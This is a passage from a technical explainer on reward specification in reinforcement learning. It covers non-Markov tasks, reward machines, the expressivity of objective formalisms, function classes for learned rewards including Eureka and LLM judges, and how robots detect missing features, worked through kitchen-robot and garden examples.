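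Risk aversion causes a similar problem. An ordinary agent prefers an even chance of 11 or nothing to a certain 5, because the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model caution by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, so that the certain 5 counts as 2.24 and the gamble as 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can express this caution. If two Markov rewards put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and γ is at least 0.5, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and a square root does not have that form. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, which a Markov reward doesn't include.

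Other tasks depend on what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks and give the example of an instruction to remain able to return to the start. If the corridor from earlier had a one-way door from cell 2 to cell 3, stepping into cell 3 would break this rule, but without the door it wouldn't. For any one environment, there is a Markov reward that ranks policies as the modal task does, but no single Markov reward does so in every environment unless the modal part makes no real difference. A designer who knows about the door can add a penalty for cell 3. But reinforcement learning is often attractive because nobody knows the environment in advance, so Skalse and Abate consider modal tasks largely out of reach.

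### Adding memory

The garden has a simple remedy. The robot's state in plot B doesn't include what it planted in plot A, so the designer can add its last action to the state:

| State | Reward for beans | Reward for corn |
|---|---|---|
| Plot A | 0 | 0 |
| Plot B, after beans | 0 | 1 |
| Plot B, after corn | 1 | 0 |

Both acceptable policies now earn 1 on every visit to plot B, which gives a return of 4.74. The other two policies earn nothing. According to Bowling and colleagues, *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simple procedure for constructing states resolves the two-state example.

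Memory also helps with the other tasks that depend on the past. On the grid, the state can include the agent's last direction, and the agent can get a reward of 1 for repeating it. For a cautious agent, the state can include the total collected so far, and the reward for each step can be the increase in the square root of that total. A step that raises the total from 4 to 9 would get a reward of 1.

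However, a table that covers the full history grows quickly. After 20 plantings, the robot could have planted any of about a million sequences of crops, and the table would need entries for all of them. A reward machine stores only what the task requires. It has a finite number of memory states, a rule for moving between them after each step, and a reward function attached to each move. The garden's machine needs to remember only the last crop. The agent usually sees the machine's memory state along with its own situation. Otherwise, planting corn in plot B would earn 1 on some visits and 0 on others, and the agent could not see why.

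*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) points out that ordinary reward machines can't handle tasks that require counting, because their memory is finite. If the robot should end up planting corn exactly as often as beans, over a season of any length, it has to track the difference between the two counts, which can outgrow any fixed number of memory states. The paper builds reward machines from a richer specification language that can express such tasks.

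Designers can generate these machines from written goals instead of drawing them by hand. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, works with goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always avoid the fire" and "eventually reach the charger". Most methods turn the statement into an automaton (a machine with memory states like those above) and combine it with the environment's states. According to Shao, earlier methods that guaranteed an optimal policy needed a lot of experience and left it unclear how to choose important settings. An agent can also learn the machine. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) describes an algorithm that runs experiments in the environment and infers a finite-state reward machine from the results.

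### Seventeen ways to specify an objective

Reward machines and temporal logic are two of the 17 ways of specifying an objective that Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared. In their terms, one formalism can express another if it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every environment. They settled this for all 289 ordered pairs. Five of the formalisms show the range:

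| Formalism | How it scores a policy | A ranking it cannot produce |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum of step rewards | One plot of each crop, either way round |
| Reward machine | The same, with a finite memory | Full credit for reaching a goal eventually, however late |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a statement about the whole run is true | Three deterministic policies in strict order, in a deterministic environment |
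| Limit-average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | A quick route ahead of a slow one to the same resting place |
| Any function of the whole run | Expected value of the function | Full credit for at least a 50 per cent chance of an outcome, and no more for a higher chance |

The reward machine fails on its example because its discounted return changes gradually with the policy. An agent that sets off for the goal with a probability of 1 per cent at each step will eventually get there, and so will one with a probability of 0.001 per cent. Both deserve full credit, but an agent that never sets off deserves none. A discounted return can't jump from none to full credit as soon as the probability rises above zero.

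Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They prove the results about expressiveness, but the claim about optimisation is their judgement, because they didn't study how hard each formalism is to use. The most expressive formalism in their hierarchy is a direct ranking of every policy. It can express anything by definition, but they doubt anyone could optimise it in general.

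### Learned rewards with and without a history

Learning the reward doesn't by itself remove these limits. In Christiano and colleagues' method, a person compared whole clips, but the reward model scored each moment separately and added up the scores. Subramani and colleagues note that many reward-learning methods share this structure and so assume that a Markov reward can express the task.

Suppose a judge watches clips of two plantings, one in each plot, and always prefers a clip with both crops to a clip with only one. A reward model scores each planting separately and adds the scores. Raising its score for corn in plot B improves the fit when the robot planted beans in plot A and worsens it by as much when the robot planted corn there. If all the pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives both crops the same score in each plot, so the model predicts an even split on comparisons the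 judge always decides the same way. Its loss stays at log 2, or about 0.69, however many comparisons the judge makes. This loss is all approximation error, and a larger neural network has the same error if it still scores one planting at a time.

*Non-markovian Reward Modelling From Trajectory Labels Via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that people judge each step independently. It uses multiple instance learning, a method for data in which only groups of items have labels. Here the group is a trajectory, its label is the return, and the rewards of the individual steps are unknown. The resulting models capture how the value of one step depends on others. When a program supplied the labels instead of people, the models recovered the tasks' hidden memory states, and agents trained on the models did at least as well as agents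 that could see the true hidden states and rewards. These results don't show how well the method works with human judgements, which are less consistent.

A reward model that scores each step on its own therefore has the same limits as a table, while a model that reads the whole history can give credit for one plot of each crop. It can also return a score at every step if it reads the history up to that step each time. But reading the history doesn't solve every problem in this section. The limit on average emissions concerns many episodes, and the coin-toss argument applies to a score for a whole episode as well as to a sum of step rewards. A modal task depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which its history may not show.

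When a language model answers a single request, the reward model usually scores the whole response, so it can reward consistent spelling, whether British or American. But suppose a company wants its chatbot to use the same spelling with every customer and doesn't mind which. If the reward model scores each response separately, any scores that make both consistent policies optimal also make it optimal to use British spelling for one customer and American for another. To express the company's preference, the reward model would have to score responses to different customers together.

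## How does the choice of function class decide which factors a learned reward can capture?

A robot carries cups across a kitchen, and its owner cares about two factors: whether the robot moves fast or slowly, and whether the cup is full or empty. A slow trip earns 0 with either cup. A fast trip earns +2 with an empty cup, because it saves time, and −4 with a full one, because it spills the coffee. The reward doesn't depend on earlier trips, so a table with four entries expresses the task exactly.

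Suppose the designer decides to learn the reward instead, with a model that is linear in the two factors:

r = a + b × fast + c × full

Here "fast" is 1 for a fast trip and 0 for a slow one, "full" is 1 for a full cup and 0 for an empty one, and a, b and c are adjustable. Switching from slow to fast always changes the score by b. To match the owner's preferences, b would have to be positive when the cup is empty and negative when it is full, so no choice of weights works for both cases. The model therefore can't capture how the two factors interact, even though it receives both as inputs.

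If the four kinds of trip are equally common, the least-squares fit (the one with the smallest average squared error) is

r = 1.5 − fast − 3 × full.

Each weight is the difference between two averages. Fast trips average −1 and slow trips average 0, so the weight on speed is −1. Full cups average −2 and empty cups average +1, so the weight on fullness is −3.

| Trip | True reward | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
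| Slow, empty cup | 0 | 1.5 |
| Fast, empty cup | 2 | 0.5 |
| Slow, full cup | 0 | −1.5 |
| Fast, full cup | −4 | −2.5 |

The fitted reward is wrong by 1.5 for every kind of trip. It correctly gives slow trips a higher reward than fast ones when the cup is full, but it does the same when the cup is empty, so a robot trained on it would never hurry.

Learning from comparisons leads to the same mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the owner prefers the fast trip 88 per cent of the time with an empty cup and 2 per cent of the time with a full one. If she makes each comparison equally often, she chooses the fast trip about 45 per cent of the time overall. The best speed weight is log(45/55), or −0.2, and the model predicts that she will choose the fast trip 45 per cent of the time with either cup, however many comparisons she makes.

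One more term removes the error completely:

r = 2 × fast − 6 × fast × full

The product is 1 only when the trip is fast and the cup is full, so it takes 6 points from that case and leaves the other three alone. With more factors, the designer has to decide how many such terms to allow. For 20 yes-or-no factors, the choice looks like this:

| Function class | Adjustable parameters |
|---|---|
| Linear | 21 |
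| Linear, plus the product of every pair | 211 |
| Full table | 1,048,576 |

The full table can represent any interaction, even one among all 20 factors, but a value learned for one combination doesn't carry over to any other. The 211-parameter model shares what it learns across combinations but can't represent a rule that needs three factors together. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that anyone who picks a function class implicitly assumes it contains what the person teaching the robot wants.

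### Weighted sums of features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned rewards from demonstrations instead of comparisons. In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert performs the task and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. They assumed that this function is a weighted sum of k features, which the designer chooses in advance:

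R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each φ measures something about the state s, such as whether a car is in the right-hand lane, and each w is an unknown weight. Because the sum is linear, the expected return of a policy is also a weighted sum:

expected return = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₖμₖ

Here μ₁ is the discounted total of the first feature that the policy collects on average, and so on. Two policies with the same feature totals therefore have the same return, whatever the weights are. So the algorithm can match the expert's return by finding a policy with the same feature totals, without knowing the true weights. If the two sets of totals are within ε of each other, and the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, the returns differ by at most ε.

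To find such a policy, the algorithm searches for weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. It trains a new policy on those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin is below ε. A person can then choose a policy from the collection, or the algorithm can mix several policies at random so that their average totals match the expert's.

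Abbeel and Ng tried this in a driving simulator with 15 features, which recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and they judged from watching that the algorithm had learned to imitate all five. The learned weight on collisions was −0.08 when the driver avoided other cars and +0.23 when the driver aimed for them.

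The kitchen robot shows how much the guarantee depends on linearity. Suppose the expert goes fast with empty cups and slowly with full ones, and half of the cups are full. The features are "fast" and "full", and the expert averages 0.5 on each per trip. A robot that goes fast with full cups and slowly with empty ones also averages 0.5 on each. Despite this match, the expert earns an average of 1 per trip and the robot earns −2.

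Abbeel and Ng show that when the true reward isn't quite linear in the features, the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest gap between the true reward and the linear one. In the cups example, that gap is at least 1.5 for any linear reward, and the robot loses 3 per trip, so the loss can be large despite the bound.

Adding "fast × full" as a third feature lets the algorithm tell the expert from the opposite robot, because the expert's average on it is 0 and the opposite robot's is 0.5. "Linear" describes how the model combines its features, and the features themselves can be as complicated as the designer likes. Abbeel and Ng note that a separate feature for every state and action allows any reward function, which is a reward table again. Otherwise, the designer has to think of the right features beforehand, and even 20 factors form 190 pairs.

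### Similar situations, similar rewards

Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the weighted sum in 2011. A Gaussian process stores the rewards of some reference situations and infers the reward of any other situation from how closely it resembles them. Apart from an overall scale, their basic measure of resemblance between two situations x and y is

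exp(−½ × [λ₁(x₁ − y₁)² + λ₂(x₂ − y₂)² + …]),

where x₁ and y₁ are the values of the first feature, and so on. Fitting adjusts the λs along with the stored rewards. A feature with a λ near zero has almost no effect, while a large λ lets the reward change sharply as that feature changes.

With all four kinds of trip as reference situations, a Gaussian process can give each its own reward, so it can represent the cups. It also predicts rewards for situations it has no data on. Suppose both λs are 1 and the model has the true reward for every kind of trip except a fast one with a full cup. That trip has a resemblance of 0.61 to the fast trip with an empty cup, which earned 2, and the other two kinds earned nothing. The model predicts 0.61 × 2, or about 1.2, for the missing trip, whose true reward is −4.

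Levine and colleagues compared the Gaussian process with a linear model, using the same demonstrations and the same assumptions about the expert's mistakes. One test used a 32 × 32 grid with coloured objects scattered over it. A cell had a positive reward if it was within three cells of one colour and within two cells of another, a negative reward if it was near only the first colour, and no reward otherwise. Whether being near the first colour was good or bad therefore depended on whether the second was also nearby.

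With 16 or more eight-step demonstrations, policies trained on the Gaussian process's reward did as well as policies trained on the true reward. The linear model improved with more demonstrations but still did worse in tests with up to 128.

In another test, the expert drove as fast as possible but, within two car lengths of a police vehicle, never exceeded twice the speed of traffic. With simple yes-or-no features, the Gaussian process was only slightly better than the earlier methods on the highway where the demonstrations took place, but much better on new highways. The linear reward had evidently relied on features that happened to correlate with the right behaviour on the original road, so testing only there would have hidden most of the problem. Levine and colleagues say they chose tasks that would be hard for linear models, and would expect the linear and Gaussian process methods to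 perform similarly if the designer already had good features.

### Features that the model builds itself

A neural network computes its own intermediate features. In a simple kind, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces any negative result with zero. Two such units are enough for the cups:

r = 2 × max(0, fast) − 6 × max(0, fast + full − 1)

The second unit is 1 when the trip is fast and the cup is full, and 0 otherwise, so it can replace the product. The designer didn't have to list it as a feature, because fitting can find the weights that create it.

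Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted networks like this to demonstrations. They assumed that the probability of a path is proportional to e raised to its total reward, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula when there are only two paths to choose from. Their training rule separates the evidence from the function class. The correction to each parameter is the sum, over all states, of

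(expert's visits − current policy's visits) × (effect of the parameter on that state's reward).

The first bracket is the same for every function class, but the second, which spreads the evidence over the parameters, depends entirely on the class.

A policy that chooses its speed at random makes a quarter of its trips fast with an empty cup and another quarter fast with a full cup. The expert makes half of its trips fast with an empty cup and none fast with a full one. The expert's share minus the policy's is therefore +0.25 for the empty cup and −0.25 for the full cup. In a table, the reward for going fast with an empty cup goes up and the reward for going fast with a full cup goes down. In the linear model, one weight controls both rewards, so the two corrections cancel and the speed weight stays at zero. If the designer adds the product of speed and fullness as a term, its weight gets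 a correction of −0.25 and the model starts to separate the two cases.

Wulfmeier and colleagues designed a harder test called Binaryworld. Every cell of a grid is red or blue, and a cell's reward depends on the number of blue cells in the 3 × 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise, so the color of any single cell is of little use for predicting it.

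If the rewards are 1 and −1 and both colours are equally likely, a linear model fitted by least squares subtracts about 0.11 for each blue cell. It gives its highest score, 0.49, to a block with no blue cells, though that block's true reward is 0. A block with four blue cells, which has a true reward of 1, scores only 0.05.

Another class in the comparison builds its reward from logical rules such as "fast and full". One rule would be enough for the cups, but Wulfmeier and colleagues put the number that Binaryworld needs at 512, one for every colouring of the block. (Only 252 of these colourings have a reward other than zero.) A network can do it with four hidden units. If n is the number of blue cells, then

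r = max(0, n − 3) − 3 × max(0, n − 4) + 3 × max(0, n − 5) − max(0, n − 6)

is 1 when n is 4, −1 when n is 5, and 0 for every other count.

The experiments mostly followed this pattern. With 128 demonstrations, a network with two hidden layers reconstructed the reward accurately, while the linear model and the logical rules did poorly. The Gaussian process predicted the correct reward for some blocks that appeared in the demonstrations, but not for blocks that didn't. It could have represented the correct reward, but it assumed that similar blocks have similar rewards, and here changing the colour of one cell can turn a reward of 1 into −1.

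The Gaussian process learned a good reward from few demonstrations on the grid with coloured objects, where its assumption suits the task better, and the network needed more demonstrations to do as well. So a wider function class is not better for every task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, 2015) reports that learning the features and the reward together also works within the Gaussian-process approach, and that it beat the best earlier methods on both kinds of grid and on highway driving.

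Wulfmeier and colleagues also removed the prepared features and gave the network only the raw contents of each cell. Its first layers combined neighbouring cells, so it could compute distances and counts from them. It needed more demonstrations, but with enough of them, its results approached those obtained with the prepared features.

### Existence is not discovery

Neural networks are universal approximators. Wulfmeier and colleagues cite the result that a sufficiently large two-layer network can represent any function of binary inputs or any piecewise linear function. This result proves that suitable weights exist, but not that a neural reward model can learn whatever people care about.

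The universal approximation theorem doesn't limit how large the network may need to be. The simplest construction for 20 yes-or-no factors uses one hidden unit for each of the 1,048,576 combinations, which is no more compact than a lookup table. Many rewards, including Binaryworld's, need far fewer units, but the theorem doesn't identify those rewards.

Nor does it make the data sufficient. Suppose the owner has rated every kind of trip except a fast one with a full cup, because nobody has tried that yet. The function

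r = 2 × fast + k × fast × full

fits all her ratings perfectly for any value of k. With k = −6 it is the true reward, and with k = 6 it gives the robot 8 points for spilling the coffee. A larger network would only add more functions that fit. What the model predicts for the missing case depends on its starting weights, the training procedure and any built-in preference for simple functions, none of which came from the owner.

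In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) describe a robot arm whose user wants it to keep a cup of liquid away from a laptop. After one demonstration, the robot could just as well conclude that the user wants the cup upright or likes curved movements. It needs many varied demonstrations to rule out such explanations. They suggest teaching the robot each feature separately first. For example, the user moves the arm from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance, and the robot learns a feature whose value falls steadily along that path. In most of their tests, rewards built on features learned this way worked better in new situations than rewards that a network learned from demonstrations alone.

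Even with perfect data, the fitting may not reach the best weights. Training improves a network in small steps and can stop at a solution that no small step improves, even when a better one exists elsewhere. Levine and colleagues had this problem with one version of their Gaussian process and had to restart the fitting from several random points. A function can also depend only on its inputs, so if nobody measures whether the cup is full, the learned reward cannot take it into account, whatever the function class.

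### Programs written by a language model

A few lines of code can also express a reward for the cups, returning −4 if the trip is fast and the cup is full, 2 if the trip is fast and the cup is empty, and 0 otherwise. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write short reward programs for simulated robots. They gave it a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define the available variables, such as an object's position or turning speed.

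The function class is in principle every program that uses those variables, but in practice it is limited to programs that GPT-4 is likely to write. One such program, for a robot hand that had to turn an object, rewarded the right orientation and fingertips close to the object, and penalized the object's spinning. The penalty was zero up to a certain speed, jumped to its maximum just above that speed, and then shrank as the object spun faster. Multiplying speed by a fixed weight cannot produce this pattern.

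Code has no weights to adjust in small steps, so Eureka searches for a good reward program instead. GPT-4 writes 16 programs, and the system trains a policy on each and measures how well the policies do the task. GPT-4 receives the best program, with a record of how each part of its reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. Eureka repeated this for five rounds in each of five separate runs. The best programs did better than rewards written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks.

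An earlier method, L2R, also uses a language model, but only to fill in a template and set the parameters of ready-made reward functions. Ma and colleagues built these functions from parts of the human experts' rewards where they could, which gave L2R an advantage. L2R matched Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. It did much worse on tasks with many joints to control, even when both methods tried the same number of programs, which Ma and colleagues attribute to its lack of expressivity.

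Eureka still needed a good way to search the wider class. Two rounds of 16 programs gave better results than 32 programs written in a single round. Eureka's average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent without the record of how each part of the reward changed.

When Ma and colleagues also started some searches from the human experts' rewards, the results were better than either the human rewards or Eureka's own. They suggest that designers usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. The kitchen robot's designer would fit this pattern if he measured both speed and fullness but gave each a separate weight.

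The search is also limited by its fixed measure of success, because a program gains no advantage from including a factor that the measure leaves out. When Ma and colleagues replaced the measure with written comments from a person, a simulated humanoid learned to run a little more slowly but more steadily. A large majority of 20 people who compared videos preferred this version to the one trained on Eureka's original reward.

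### Pretrained networks with a scoring layer

The usual reward model for text, a language model with an added scoring layer, ends in a weighted sum of the language model's internal numbers, h:

r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

This is Abbeel and Ng's formula with a constant added, except that the network computes the features. It learned most of them during its original training on text, before anyone collected comparisons.

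Such features make it much easier to capture interactions. A confident tone, for instance, improves a correct answer but makes a wrong one more harmful. If one of the numbers in h is high only for answers that are both confident and wrong, the scoring layer can penalise those answers with a single weight. If h recorded only confidence and correctness, each on its own scale, the layer would fail in the same way as the linear model of the cups. Developers who fit only the scoring layer are therefore limited to weighted sums of the existing features, but they can change the features too if they train the whole network.

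The form of the labels also affects which factors a model captures. To train an outcome reward model, developers give every token of a solution the same label, depending on whether the final answer was right. Lambert notes that this training doesn't capture errors in the reasoning. For example, a solution in which two mistakes cancel out gets the same labels as a sound one. A process reward model scores each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, so its training data can distinguish the two solutions.

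The range of scores a reward model can output is also part of its function class. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested the effect of this range by fitting three versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes video and text, to the same kind of labelled video from simulated robot tasks. The first version could output only 0 for failure or 1 for success, the second any number from 0 to 1 to show progress, and the third one of five levels of progress. They then used each version to train policies in three tasks, with three runs per task.

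Policies trained on either the five-level or the continuous progress score learned nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's true success signal, and the continuous score did no better than the five-level one. Policies trained on the learned success score did much worse. The true signal was also either 0 or 1, so the narrower class contained a reward that worked well, but fitting didn't find it. One possible reason is that a wrong success score is off by the whole range, whereas a progress score that is wrong by one level is off by a quarter of it.

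Among models with five levels, accuracy on unseen episodes correlated at 0.83 with the success of the policies trained with those models. The experiment varied the scores a model could give but not how it combined factors, so it doesn't show how much interactions between factors matter in these tasks.

### Judges that write out their reasoning

A language model can also judge responses in words. Lambert gives a widely used prompt for comparing two answers on qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity. The model is instructed to ignore the answers' length and order, write a short explanation, and then name the better answer or declare a tie. People call this a generative reward model, or LLM-as-a-judge.

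Letting a judge write before it scores widens the function class. Suppose a response claims to have added up 30 receipts. A network with a scoring layer must check the total internally, within a fixed number of layers, by the time it reaches the end of the response. A judge can write down a running total and use it in the next step. The judge's instructions also act as a kind of parameter. Someone who wants it to penalise speed only when the cup is full can say so in a sentence, without collecting new comparisons or refitting the model. However, length may still affect the verdict of a judge instructed to ignore it.

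A verdict of "A", "B" or "tie" is also coarser than a score, since a slight improvement and a large one produce the same verdict. If the judge samples its words at random, it may explain the same pair differently a second time and reach the opposite verdict, so strictly speaking it is a random process rather than a reward function. Lambert describes a common remedy, making the judge always choose the most probable next word.

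Lambert reports that judges, despite their wider function class, have tended to do worse than existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks, and takes this as a sign that fitted reward models remain important. Lee and colleagues found something similar for robots. They tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 videos of real robots, using the five levels of progress, and no model did well on every kind of task. Two models that they had trained on 45,000 scored episodes, with only 4 and 8 billion parameters, came first and fourth, outperforming much larger general-purpose models. In training on real robots, the 8-billion-parameter model led to more successful policies than Google's robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but rewards from people still worked better.

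Many developers use a judge only to label comparisons, then fit a separate reward model to the labels. The policy never receives the judge's verdicts, so the fitted model's function class limits which factors the reward can capture. A judge might choose the fast trip whenever the cup is empty and the slow trip whenever it is full. If the designer fits the linear model to equal numbers of these verdicts, the speed weight is exactly zero, and the robot has no reason to prefer either speed, whether the cup is empty or full.

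## What happens when people care about something the reward model cannot represent?

Suppose the kitchen robot cannot tell whether a cup is full. The reward model then receives the same inputs for a fast trip with a full cup as for a fast trip with an empty one, so it gives both trips the same score, whether it is a weighted sum or a large neural network. Bobu and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper on teaching features to robots that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, however powerful the function that combines them.

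Reward models for text have the same limit. A reward model that receives a summary but not the source document must give the summary the same score whether it is accurate or invented.

### What the model learns instead

The owner can still see into the cups, so her ratings for fast trips are still 2 with an empty cup and −4 with a full one. The model can give fast trips only one score, and the least-squares fit is their average. If a share p of the cups is full,

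fitted reward for a fast trip = 2 × (1 − p) − 4 × p = 2 − 6p.

A slow trip earns 0, so the best policy under this reward is "always fast" when fewer than a third of the cups are full and "always slow" when more than a third are.

| Share of cups full | Fitted reward for a fast trip | Best policy | Its true reward per trip | With fullness known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | Always fast | 1.4 | 1.8 |
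| 25% | 0.5 | Always fast | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | −0.4 | Always slow | 0 | 1.2 |
| 50% | −1.0 | Always slow | 0 | 1.0 |

Not knowing which cups are full lowers the robot's average the most when exactly a third of them are full. Both policies then average 0, while a robot that could tell full cups from empty ones would average 1.33.

If the owner makes comparisons instead of giving ratings, the policy switches at a different point. As before, she chooses the fast trip 88 per cent of the time when the cup is empty and 2 per cent when it is full, so she chooses it 54 per cent of the time overall when 40 per cent of the cups are full. The fitted model therefore scores fast trips higher, even though they lose 0.4 points on average, and it continues to do so until about 44 per cent of the cups are full. A comparison records that a spill is worse than a slow trip but gives little information about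 how much worse, so the model's penalty for spills is too small.

An input that correlates with the missing one can partly replace it. Suppose half of the trips start at the coffee machine, where 90 per cent of the cups are full, and half start at the table, where 10 per cent are. A model that takes the starting point as input scores fast trips at −3.4 from the machine and 1.4 from the table. The robot then hurries only from the table and averages 0.7 per trip, compared with the 1.0 it could average if the model also took fullness as input. But if people start leaving empty cups by the machine, the robot will carry those slowly too.

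### Certain of the wrong answer

A robot using Bayesian methods can represent uncertainty about its reward by giving a probability to each setting of the reward model's parameters and updating these probabilities as evidence comes in. We might hope that the robot would stay uncertain if it could not represent what its owner wants.

In the cup example, the robot becomes more certain as it sees more comparisons. Suppose half of the cups are full and the model's only parameter is the reward for a fast trip. The value that best fits the owner's comparisons is again −0.2. After 10,000 comparisons, the robot assigns nearly all the probability to values between −0.24 and −0.16. The true reward is either 2 or −4, depending on whether the cup is full, so the robot is almost certain of a value that is wrong for every cup.

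This happens because the probabilities of the hypotheses have to add up to 1, so even when every hypothesis fits badly, the least bad one still gets most of the probability. Bobu and colleagues argued in 2020 that such methods treat human input as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, without checking whether any of them is.

### Measuring how well the features explain a person

Their answer was to estimate a second quantity, β, alongside the person's preferences. They assumed that the probability of a demonstration is proportional to

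e^(−β × cost),

where the cost is a weighted sum of features, so a low cost corresponds to a high reward. With β = 0, the person acts at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably she picks the option with the lowest cost. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues kept a joint probability for every combination of weights and β, and interpreted a low β as a sign that the features did not explain what the person was doing.

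Doubling the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so they fixed the overall size of the weights. In the cup example, where speed is the only feature, a fast trip can then have a reward of only +1 or −1, and β has to account for how consistently the owner chooses.

| Cups in the data | Owner chooses the fast trip | Best-fitting reward for a fast trip | Best-fitting β |
|---|---|---|---|
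| All empty | 88% | +1 | 2 |
| All full | 2% | −1 | 4 |
| Half full, half empty | 45% | −1 | 0.2 |

The owner is equally careful in all three cases. Her choices look almost random in the last one only because the model lacks the factor that explains them.

When β is low, a robot can stop and ask what the person meant, ignore the input and carry on, or plan with the updated probabilities as usual. The last option works because at β = 0 every demonstration is equally likely under any weights, so the input doesn't change the robot's beliefs about the weights.

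Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table with a laptop on it. The robot could represent three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop. Its model included 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the correct weights with high confidence from ten of the 12 demonstrations. The most likely β was around 100 for one good demonstration, but around 1 for all 12 together because two people had come too close to the laptop. The robot still identified the right feature from the combined demonstrations. People then tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which none of the robot's features measured. As intended, the probability was spread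 across all the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of β.

The method failed when the starting position changed. People were again keeping the robot away from their bodies, but some of their paths now also avoided the laptop. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took a direct route that ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations produced low confidence. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the robot still favoured the explanation that people cared about the laptop, though less confidently than when they really were avoiding it. Varied demonstrations can therefore reveal that the robot has mistaken a stand-in for the real factor, but only if some of them separate the two.

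β can also be low when nothing is missing. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance at every point on the path, so the ideal movement drops the cup to table height immediately and then slides it across. Most people lowered it gradually. One such demonstration left the robot unsure what they wanted, although all 12 together led it to the right feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

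### Learning less from a push

People often correct a robot by pushing it while it works. The robot then has to respond almost immediately, and computing a joint probability takes too long. Bobu and colleagues instead estimated β from how efficient the push was. If u is the person's push and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, the estimate is inversely proportional to

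|u|² − |u*|².

Suppose the robot's reward model represents only height. Someone pushes its arm down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 1. A push of 3 straight down would have changed the height just as much, so the difference between the squared forces is 10 − 9 = 1. If the sideways force is 4 instead, the difference is 25 − 9 = 16 and the estimated β is 16 times smaller. In that case, the person was probably trying to change something other than height.

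The robot converts this estimate into a probability that its features explain the push, using earlier pushes whose purpose was known. It then scales the change to its weights by that probability, so a push that its features don't explain has almost no effect.

In a study with 12 new participants, the robot either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and people pushed it to correct the fault. In two of the four tasks, the robot had no feature for what people were correcting. In those tasks, robots that estimated β ended up closer to the desired behaviour than robots with a fixed β (p = 0.001), and their weights fluctuated less during learning. When the robot did have the right feature, the two methods did not differ significantly.

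Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. When someone straightens a cup, estimating β keeps the robot from learning something false about the cup's height, but the robot still doesn't learn that cups should be upright.

### Why a richer class can hide the problem

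A richer function class often makes a missing factor less likely. But the more functions a class contains, the more likely one of them is to explain any given input, even if none is right. The robot may then mistake a missing factor for a little noise. Bobu and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest limitation of their work.

In an extreme version of this, the reward model in the cup example also takes each trip's number as an input and stores a separate reward for every number. It can then match all of the owner's ratings exactly, such as 2 for trip 17 and −4 for trip 18, even though both trips were fast. The fit gives no sign that fullness is missing, but the stored rewards give no basis for predicting the reward for trip 19.

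More data can reveal the problem if they are varied enough that no single wrong function fits them all. A rich class of functions therefore needs more data both to learn the reward and to show that it can't. The experiments used only a few features and simple arm movements, so they don't show how well β would work for a large neural network.

### Teaching the missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) has the robot ask a person to demonstrate a missing feature. When someone's push gives a low β, the robot requests several feature traces, the guided movements described earlier, along which the feature steadily weakens. It fits a small neural network to the traces and adds the result to its list of features. It then uses the original push, which it can now explain, to update its weights.

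Each position in a trace should have a higher feature value than every later one, so a trace of 31 positions gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs. The network learns from these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to feature values instead of rewards. Another term in the loss encourages all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. With ten traces, the person supplies about 4,700 pairs without assigning any numerical values.

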